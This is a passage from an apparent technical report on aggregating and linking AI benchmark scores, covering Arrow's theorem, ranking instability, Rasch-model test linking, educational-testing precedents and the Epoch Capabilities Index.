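In real data, adding one model to a ranking by average place can change the order of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's results for MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects, to rank models in each subject by their average place on measures such as accuracy, response time and output length. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models. Adding a version of Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind two models that had ranked below it. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place for speed and GPT-3.5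 didn't. Adding a model caused flips of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. These rankings combined different measures within a subject, which probably disagree more than accuracy scores from different subjects would.

Missing results can distort any average, including an average of win rates. In an example from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, and another has 0.8 on all three. The second model has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6. If the first model's developer doesn't report the third result, that model's average rises to 0.9 and it ranks above the second model.

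One practical advantage of the mean win rate is that it is harder to manipulate by training a model on a benchmark's tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to top a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 22 tasks under the mean win rate but only 13 under the ordinary average. On MMLU, it would need 44.5 of the 57 subjects under the mean win rate and 16 under the average. One likely reason is that a perfect score on a single hard task can add many points to an average, while a win counts the same whatever the margin.

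### Arrow's theorem

A natural way to stop a third system from interfering is to compare systems two at a time and rank the one that wins more tasks above the other. This can produce a circle. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three systems, here called P, Q and R:

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | P | Q |

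P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so whichever system is ranked first, another beats it on most tasks. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues searched through sets of three measures in the MMLU data and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. With three or more systems, no method that uses only the order of the systems on each task can satisfy all of these conditions:

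- It turns every possible combination of task results into a complete ranking without circles.
- If one system beats another on every task, it ranks above that system overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third system can't affect it.
- No single task decides the order of every pair regardless of the other tasks.

The mean win rate violates the third condition, and pairwise comparison violates the first. Ranking the systems by a single benchmark satisfies the first three but violates the fourth.

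The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary averages because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. The difference between two systems' averages doesn't depend on a third system. But this stability requires assuming that a point on one benchmark is worth a fixed number of points on another, and nobody knows that number when the benchmarks' difficulties are unknown.

Arrow's first condition covers every possible combination of results, but real results are often more orderly. If all the tasks rank the systems in the same order, any sensible method will reproduce that order. A weaker kind of agreement is enough to prevent circles. Suppose the systems can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Comparing systems two at a time then gives a consistent ranking, though some pairs may tie if the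 number of measures is even. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU, and this pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of them (41%).

### More varied tests and less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured the problem on 18 existing collections of benchmarks. For each one, they calculated its diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between tasks. Diversity is zero when every task gives the same order and one when the orders are as good as random. They also searched for changes that would alter the overall ranking as much as possible without changing the order on any task. For collections that use averages, these changes include giving random answers to some of a task's questions. For collections that use win rates, the changes involve adding or removing other models.

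The more diverse a collection was, the more its ranking could change. None of the 18 collections balanced diversity and stability better than a straight line between two extremes, which were a single task copied many times, with perfect stability and no diversity, and a set of random rankings, with full diversity and very little stability. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most damaging changes, so their results show how fragile the rankings can be, and an ordinary update would usually change them less.

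Random answers shrink the gaps between systems on one task, which has the same effect as lowering that task's weight. Suppose a third of the problems in the easier set have wrong answers on file. A's score there falls from 40% to 26.7%, and B's falls from 60% to 40%. B still leads on that set, but A now leads in the equal-weight average, by 23.3% to 22.5%.

If one system does better than another on every task, it ranks higher whatever weights the tasks are given, but if each does better on some tasks, their order depends on the weights. This partly explains the trade-off in using a varied collection of tasks, which gives a fuller picture of the systems but makes any single ranking depend more on choices that the test results can't determine.

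### The Artificial Analysis index

These choices can lower a model's score without the model becoming less capable. Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. In September, the model scored 50 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra went from 61 on version 4.1.1 to 53 on version 4.3. Both scores fell because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder.

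Version 4.2, released between those two on 4 September, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, which no longer separated the best models. Version 4.3 moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of banking conversations with one on business workflows. Changes like these can lower scores quickly. For a model that scores 90% on one test and matches Astra's 33.2% on GDP.pdf, moving 10% of the weight from that test to GDP.pdf lowers the index by 5.7 points.

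Scores from different versions therefore can't go on the same graph. Someone who compared Fable 5's 60 in June with Fable 5.1's 53 in September would conclude that the newer model was much worse. On version 4.3, which includes both models, Fable 5.1 leads 53 to 50.

A new version can also change how models rank. On version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to Aigazine. Version 4.0 replaced three of the tests in January 2026, and Opus 4.5 then led 49 to 48. The one-point lead could be noise, but Gemini 3 Pro lost its three-point lead even though neither model had changed.

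The index is not an expected success rate, even for a hypothetical workload, because it combines different kinds of scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists parts that measure accuracy, the avoidance of false answers, partial credit and head-to-head comparisons. On the business workflows, for example, Astra earned 68.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6%. The index uses the partial-credit score and gives that test a weight of 5%. Using the completion rate instead would have lowered Astra's total by 1.3 points.

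AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share of the available credit by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Astra's lead of about 85 rating points over GPT-5.6 Sol becomes a lead of 4.25 percentage points on that test and about 0.6 points in the index, where the test has a weight of 15%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the effect of the lead without changing the test's official weight.

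Version 5.0, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Artificial Analysis considers the index a more useful summary than any other existing metric. It may be for a rough overall comparison, but few people's work divides equally among those four categories. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 comes from scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. If knowledge work had half the weight and the other three shared the rest equally, the total would be about 31. If science had half the weight instead, the total would be about 22.

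## Linking tests through shared questions or shared test-takers

Educational testers estimate how difficult questions are from records of who solved which ones. If two tests share questions or test-takers, those records can sometimes put both tests on one scale. Averaging scores across tests, by contrast, requires someone to choose the weights and leaves the difficulty of each test unknown.

### The Rasch model

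The simplest version uses the logistic curve from the first section. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it as a model of test results in 1960, and it is the most basic model in item response theory:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Suppose two systems attempt the same two items, with difficulties 0 and 2.

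| System | Item 1 (b = 0) | Item 2 (b = 2) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = 0) | 50% | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Stronger (θ = 3) | 95% | 73% | 22 | 2 |

In percentage points, the gap between the items depends on which system takes them. In log-odds it doesn't, because a system's log-odds on an item are θ − b, and θ disappears when we subtract one item from the other:

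(θ − b₁) − (θ − b₂) = b₂ − b₁

Real results are passes and failures instead of probabilities, but the ability still cancels. The weaker system solves item 1 and fails item 2 about 44% of the time, and does the reverse about 6% of the time. For the stronger system, the figures are 26% and 3.5%. The ratio is about 7.4 in both cases, and its natural logarithm is 2, the difference in difficulty. One can therefore estimate this difference by pooling the results of many test-takers of different abilities, counting those who solved only item 1 and those who solved only item 2, and taking the logarithm of the ratio. Test-takers who solved both or neither don't affect the estimate.

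In *Subject difficulty*, Bramley (2011) gives an invented example with exam subjects in place of items. Of the students who took both Biology and Psychology, 300 got an A only in Psychology and 50 got an A only in Biology. The natural logarithm of 300/50 is 1.8, so an A in Biology is 1.8 units harder than an A in Psychology.

The cancellation works only if the model is right. A common extension gives each item its own steepness a, which makes the log-odds a(θ − b). If two items differ in steepness, the difference between their log-odds depends on the system's ability. Suppose item 1 has steepness 1 and difficulty 0, while item 2 has steepness 2 and difficulty 1. A system of ability 0 has log-odds of 0 on item 1 and −2 on item 2, so item 2 is harder for it. A system of ability 3 has log-odds of 3 on item 1 and 4 on item 2, so item 2 is easier for it.

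Differences in skill cause the same problem. At the 2025 olympiad, students did far better on problem 1 than on problem 3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and failed problem 1. If each problem is given a single difficulty value, the values can't describe both the students and the model well.

### Two ways to link tests

The simplest way to link two tests is to give both to the same test-takers. Suppose a system solves 88% of test X and 12% of test Y, and the items within each test are equally hard. Its log-odds of success are 2 on X and −2 on Y, so the items on Y are four units harder. A second system that has taken only X and solved 95% of it, with log-odds of 3, should solve about 27% of Y.

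The other way is to put some of the same questions on both tests. Suppose one group of systems takes X, a different group takes Y, and both tests include the same 20 questions, known as an anchor. The first group solves 50% of the anchor and the second solves 73%, so the second group is one unit more able. If each group also solves half of the remaining questions on its test, those on Y are one unit harder than those on X.

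Both designs assume that one ability explains the results on both tests. With shared test-takers, that ability also has to stay the same from one test to the other. The US National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) warns that students may be tired by the second test, may have picked up hints from the first, or may take the two tests far apart in time. With an AI model, testers can avoid the first two problems by starting each test with a fresh copy. But if the model has a better harness on one of the tests, that test will look easier than it is.

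The shared questions, called the anchor, have to be equally hard for both groups of models and cover the same content as the tests. If one group has trained on the anchor questions, it will look more able than it is, which will make the rest of its test look too hard.

Tests can also be linked indirectly, through a chain of other tests, and the result can be compared with a direct link. In Bramley's example, Biology is 1.6 units harder than English Literature, which is 0.5 units harder than Psychology. The indirect estimate of the gap between Biology and Psychology is 2.1 units, while the direct estimate is 1.8. If the Rasch model held exactly, the two estimates would differ only by chance, so a large mismatch suggests that the subjects don't belong on one scale.

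### What US schools learned

In 1997, President Clinton proposed national tests of reading and mathematics. Some opponents argued that new tests were unnecessary because statisticians could convert scores between the existing ones, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could link the commercial and state tests to one another and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test.

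*Uncommon Measures* (1999) concluded that linking the full set of tests wasn't feasible, and that linking only a few of them was hardly more promising unless they were very similar. It also pointed out that it is often possible to calculate a link that is misleading. For example, a formula could convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the converted score wouldn't show how well a student does mathematics. Whether a link is valid depends on the tests' content, format and margins of error, how people use the results, and what consequences the results have.

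The one clear success had been the Anchor Test Study, which in the early 1970s linked eight commercial reading tests that made up almost 90% of the reading tests states then used. The researchers gave pairs of tests to 21 groups of about 5,000 students each, and found that tests with similar content could be linked with reasonable accuracy. The contract cost $1 million. By the time the results came out, publishers had changed the tests, which made the conversion tables obsolete.

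Links between less similar tests were often accurate for averages but poor for individuals. In North Carolina, researchers could predict statewide NAEP results from the state's mathematics test with modest error, but they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). In a study of four states, the 95% interval for a student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. For an average student, that interval would run from roughly the 16th percentile to the 84th.

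Links can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that teaching had come to match the state tests more closely, which made those tests easier for each new group of students. The same could happen to an AI benchmark if developers train their models on similar tasks. A link calculated from older models would then overstate the abilities of newer ones.

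### GCSE subjects as test questions

In England, students take GCSE exams at about 16, usually in 8 to 11 subjects. In a 2008 study, Robert Coe of Durham University applied the Rasch model to the 2004 results of more than 600,000 candidates. He treated each subject as a single question and each grade as a level of partial credit. Students don't all take the same subjects, but their choices overlap enough to link the exams.

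Some subjects were more than a grade harder than others. Latin, German, Spanish and French were the hardest, and physical education, textiles, drama and media studies were the easiest. The gaps in difficulty between the top grades were, on average, twice as large as those between the bottom ones, so grades aren't equal units of ability. The differences between subjects also varied from grade to grade, so no single number describes how much harder one subject is than another.

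Later data show a similar pattern. FFT Education Datalab's *Revisiting subject difficulty at Key Stage 4* (2023) compared students' 2022 grades in each subject with their grades in English and maths. Students tended to get half a grade lower in French, German, Spanish or computer science than in English and maths, and at least half a grade higher in art and design.

The main objection is that it isn't clear what the scale measures. A maths test has a specification of what it should test, but nobody designed GCSE subjects to measure one thing together. Coe called the shared quantity "general academic ability". Bramley replies that, without a prior definition of this ability, it is unclear what the difficulty estimates mean. Coe began with 37 subjects, removed ten that fitted the model badly and then added smaller subjects, ending with 34. The final set of subjects therefore helped to define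 the ability he was measuring.

A Dutch study by Korobko and colleagues, which Bramley also describes, shows how a single scale can go wrong. Their one-ability model estimated the grades students would have got in subjects they hadn't taken. It estimated that students who had mostly chosen sciences would have done nearly as well in French and German as those who had mostly chosen languages. This was implausible, because the science students had done worse in Dutch and English, which everyone had to take. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers included several abilities in the model.

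Students also choose their subjects, partly because they like them. In an example from *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty* (2016), examinees who chose Art did 0.8 to 0.9 of a grade better in it than in their other chosen subject. Comparing pairs of subjects would make Art look easier, but the people who chose it may have been better at it. Published AI results have a similar weakness, since companies can choose which benchmarks to report.

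Coe argued that a given grade in maths indicates more general academic ability than the same grade in English. This is a narrower claim than "maths is harder than English". It is reasonable, and useful to a university comparing applicants who took different subjects, but it doesn't show that maths examiners are too strict.

Ofqual, the exams regulator, later repeated the analysis with four years of results. Its *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015) found differences generally consistent with those in earlier studies. It also found that researchers had not agreed on how to define comparability between subjects or how best to measure it.

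### Difficulty estimates for 25 AI benchmarks

Sun and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each item on 25 AI benchmarks. For most of these, they ran 12 models of widely different ability on every item, with up to 32 attempts each. For tasks that require a model to act as an agent, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. The Rasch estimate takes the models' abilities into account, whereas a simple failure rate would have depended on which models they chose. On multiple-choice tests, they also allowed for guessing.

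They then rescaled the difficulties on each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far these values were from an even spread. They used the mismatch from the first section, which is the average distance that the items have to move, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance. Suppose a benchmark has five items with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. An even spread would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the three middle items have to move by 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45. The total is 0.9, and the average over all five items is 0.18.

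Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a school science test, had the highest at 0.178, and MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test, had 0.164. The 30-problem AIME contests of 2024 to 2026 had distances of only 0.077 to 0.085.

As the first section explained, a benchmark can distort one model's lead over another by at most L times this distance, where L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. This is because moving one item by a distance d changes the lead on that item by at most L × d. If L is 0.5, the lead changes by at most 50 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest items. A distance of 0.10 then allows a distortion of up to five points, so a model that leads by ten points on the even spread will also lead on the benchmark, but a three-point lead could disappear or reverse.

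This limit applies to the models' true success rates. Sun and colleagues add a cautious allowance for chance in the observed scores. With 32 attempts per item, this allowance at 95% confidence is about two percentage points for 500 items and about nine points for 30 items. On a test as short as AIME, chance can therefore matter more than the spread of difficulty, even with many repeated runs.

An even spread of difficulties is a default target and won't suit every user. Sun and colleagues prove that it is the best worst-case choice when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ.

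The distance is also sensitive to extreme items. In the five-item example, removing the hardest item leaves difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 after rescaling. The distance drops from 0.18 to zero, although the other four items haven't changed.

These difficulties also can't be compared across benchmarks because of the rescaling. An item at 0.5 on MATH-500 is halfway between the easiest and hardest items there, and may be much easier than an item at 0.5 on AIME 2026. However, the same 12 AI models took all the benchmarks that don't involve agents, so the data could support a link through shared test-takers. Someone could fit one statistical model to all the results and test whether a single ability explains them.

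Sun and colleagues do use linking within a benchmark. When they add a new item, they keep the 12 models' estimated abilities fixed, run the models on the item and find the difficulty that best explains the results. This places the item on the benchmark's existing scale without re-estimating anything else. They used this method to expand the 2024 AIME set from 30 items to 50 and fill some large gaps in its range of difficulty.

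### Rating what a task demands

Another approach estimates difficulty from the content of a task, so the tests don't need to share questions or test-takers. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues published a scheme called ADeLe that rates each item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and various types of knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings using written rules, without information on how other systems did on the item.

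The ratings give each task a profile of demands instead of a single difficulty. A planted bug might require a lot of attention but little specialist knowledge, while a conjecture might require a lot of both knowledge and reasoning. This avoids assuming a single ability, which caused so much trouble with GCSE subjects. But level 3 in reasoning may not be as hard as level 3 in knowledge.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to answer this by tying the levels to the world's population. If a share p of all people would solve an item, its level is

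L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten would solve an item at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each kind of demand, so that a given level can represent the same share of people able to solve an item, whatever the demand.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers start with human results on school exams, reasoning tests and similar sources. They give a language model each test item, the observed success rate and a description of the people tested, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the world population. The estimate has to account for how the people tested differ from that population in age, schooling, language, health and other factors.

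To check the method, they had language models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's results. They report that errors were low with the best prompts and that the order of the scales was mostly preserved. This is encouraging, but the full sample still included only people who took the test. Extrapolating from them to the world population is a much larger step, and no data exist to check it.

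The scale also doesn't work for open problems. If nobody has solved a problem, the observed p is zero and the formula gives no finite level. With a base of 10, a problem that only one of the world's roughly eight billion people could solve would be at about level 9.9. But the original rating scheme puts everything from level 5 upwards in the top category, so a very hard olympiad problem and a conjecture that specialists have failed to resolve for decades may both end up there.

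### Predicting difficulty from features of the task

Measurable features can also predict which software tasks will be hard. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks that the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted as an agent in a standard harness. The tasks had an average of 4.8 recorded attempts each. They trained a statistical model to predict success from 54 features of the known fix, the code repository and the wording of the task.

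On 9,154 tasks held back for testing, the statistical model explained about 41% of the variation in success rates between tasks. When comparing a random task that the agent solved at least once with a random task it never solved, the model predicted a higher chance of success for the solved task 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tasks tended to be harder when the fix deleted more lines, changed more separate places or changed places further apart. Tasks in larger repositories also tended to be harder. Predictions based only on the task's wording, such as its length and ambiguous pronouns, were right just 60% of the time, and adding wording to the features of the fix and the repository barely improved predictions.

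Al-Haque and Johnson hope that developers can use such predictions to compare the difficulty of benchmarks. This would be valuable because it wouldn't require any system to have taken both benchmarks. But the predictions describe difficulty for one agent, and other tasks might be hard for an agent that searches repositories differently. The held-back tasks also came from the same collection of repositories, which averaged 29 tasks each, so the predictions could be less accurate for unfamiliar repositories.

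Features of the fix are available only if somebody knows the fix. Benchmark makers know the fixes for planted bugs because they created the bugs. Nobody has found a proof of an open conjecture, so the proof's features are unavailable.

### Linking bugs, contests and open problems

The benchmarks of planted bugs, contest problems and open problems in the earlier sections share no questions, so only systems tested on more than one kind can link them. GPT-4.1, for example, found 41 of 42 planted bugs in Mahmud's circuit designs and solved 23.9% of the easy programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The log-odds of these success rates are 3.7 and −1.2, which suggests the contest problems are 4.9 log-odds units harder.

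But GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of 114 correct circuits, or 59%, so it would have flagged many of the mutants even without noticing the fault. If we treat 59% as its guessing rate and apply the correction from the previous section, its success rate on mutants falls from 98% to 94%, and the difference in difficulty falls by a whole unit, to 3.9. Even the corrected figure applies to small circuits, and is weak evidence about bugs in a program with millions of lines of code.

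Scores near 0% or 100% make links much less precise. In the Rasch model, the information that an item provides about ability is

P × (1 − P)

This is 0.25 when the system has a 50% chance of solving the item and about 0.01 when the chance is 1% or 99%. One item at the right level therefore gives about as much information as 25 items that are far too hard or far too easy. Many items also don't help much if there are few test-takers. AIMS's *SWE-smith* lists results for 15,616 synthetic software tasks but from only three systems. If each system attempted every task once, the Rasch model could give the tasks at most two finite difficulties, one for tasks that one system solved and one for tasks that two systems solved. Tasks that all three or none of them solved would have no finite estimate.

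GPT-6 Astra's scores give only a rough estimate of how much harder the Erdős conjectures are than FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved 42 of the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems and two of the 68 conjectures. If the items within each list were equally hard and the test conditions were the same, the conjectures would be about 7.2 units harder. The 95% intervals for the two scores allow a gap of about 4 to 10 units, which means the odds of solving a conjecture could be between 65 and 30,000 times lower than the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem. The four other systems tested on the conjectures all scored zero, so their results can't narrow this range much.

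A score of zero still sets a minimum on how much harder one test is than another. Suppose a system solves all six problems at an olympiad and none of the 68 conjectures. By the calculations in the earlier sections, its true success rate is probably at least 61% on the olympiad problems and at most about 4% on the conjectures. The conjectures are then at least 3.5 units harder for it, again assuming that the items within each list are equally hard, but the scores set no upper limit on the difference.

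A better link would use a chain of tests, each only somewhat harder than the last, with several systems scoring between about 20% and 80% on both tests in each neighbouring pair. Errors would still build up along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.5 units, four links together have a standard error of 1 unit.

The most useful items at the hard end so far are the three conjectures that Astra solved on some attempts but not others. It solved conjecture 1 in two of four attempts, which would put the conjecture's difficulty at about Astra's ability. Four attempts with different budgets are too few to estimate that difficulty precisely, but they provide more information about it than any number of failures by weaker systems would.

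## Epoch's Capabilities Index

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have built a chain of this kind from existing benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that readers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and its own models appear in the ranking. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent Epoch product, and the code is public.

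### One curve for each benchmark

The formula is the logistic curve from the earlier sections, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes D. It is steep if the benchmark's items are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from trivial to very hard. Each benchmark has its own slope, whereas the Rasch model gives every item the same one.

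Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent setup. The rest come from outside sources, which often ran different models in different harnesses. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to link the benchmarks. When this rule was relaxed, most estimates barely changed, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak.

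The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. It does not use release dates or computing power.

A scale like this can be shifted or stretched without changing any predicted score (see the first section). Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande is an older test of common-sense reading. They then have 253 numbers to estimate (179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes), with about five benchmark scores for each number they estimate.

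On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points.

### Working out a prediction

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. For a model with an index value of 150, the log-odds on WeirdML are 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, which corresponds to a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, they are 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, which corresponds to 72%.

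| Index value of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Which benchmark is harder depends on the model, as with the two items of different steepness in the previous section. The weakest of these models should score lower on ARC-AGI, and the strongest should score lower on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

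Actual scores scatter widely around these curves. In an earlier set of results from Epoch AI, six models had index values between 136.2 and 136.5, so they have almost identical expected scores on the curve for OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest. Their actual scores ranged from 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51% for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

### How much a single number explains

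To measure such errors, Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores, fitted the curves to the rest, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this for each tenth. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.86). The average squared error was 0.0098, which means a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to predict whether a model will mostly pass or mostly fail a benchmark, but not which of two similar models will do better.

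Part of that 86% comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, because almost every model does well on easy benchmarks and badly on hard ones. Within individual benchmarks, the average R² was 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Those values are still impressive for a method that describes each AI model with one number.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares how benchmarks rank models, using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The drop would probably be larger if models had quite separate abilities in mathematics and coding.

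These correlations are less reliable than they look because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Two random orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also points out that benchmarks covering many years tend to agree because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, GPT-2 would rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any benchmark. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but some agreement is guaranteed because the index is calculated from their scores.

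Time horizons provide a check from outside the index. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons, kept the others for checking, and got an R² of 0.85. The line is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with an R² of 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 over the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

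Capability and time horizons both rise from one generation of models to the next, so a strong relationship between the index and time horizons over several years isn't surprising. That relationship is good evidence that the index captures the general direction of progress, but much weaker evidence that two models released in the same month with the same index value can handle tasks of the same length.

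### Claude models and the second component

Some of the errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

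In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole dataset. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases.

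The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that scores higher on any of the benchmarks gets a higher value on this component. Burnham calls it general capability.

The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to office work, computer chores and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video, visual physics and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". I would not trust a borderline component much on its own, but this one matches both the prediction errors and Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

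Burnham describes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since models that Anthropic tuned for coding agents weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

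In a deep world, a high index value would predict success on a kind of task the index doesn't cover, but in a contingent world it would do so only if developers had also worked on that kind of task. Bug-hunting is largely outside the general index, which includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch had to add 34 of them to produce a separate cyber index. Epoch also has versions for mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch scales these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering.

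### What a benchmark's total score hides

Ho and colleagues use total scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight, much as in a plain average.

Total scores also don't show how difficulty varies within a benchmark. The slope captures some of this variation, but only as a smooth spread around one midpoint. The first section's mixed test had half its items at difficulty −2 and half at 4. A single curve with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 0.37 gives the right scores of about 25%, 50% and 75% at abilities of −2, 1 and 4. But at an ability of −5 it predicts 10%, while the true score is about 2%.

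The curve can also be wrong at its ends because the paper's version runs from 0% to 100% and doesn't account for guessing or errors in the answer key.

### The index in 2026

Epoch has since changed how it calculates the general index. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but if it does, all its scores count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have replaced WinoGrande as the fixed points.

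The table shows values from Epoch AI, with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
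| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

GPT-6 Astra has since taken the lead with 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year.

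Values from different editions of the index aren't directly comparable. Epoch's earlier results list o3 at its high setting at 144.3, and the current table lists o3 at 147.1. The difference equals more than two months of progress at the current pace, but it comes from new data and methods rather than a better model.

### Scores near zero and perfect scores

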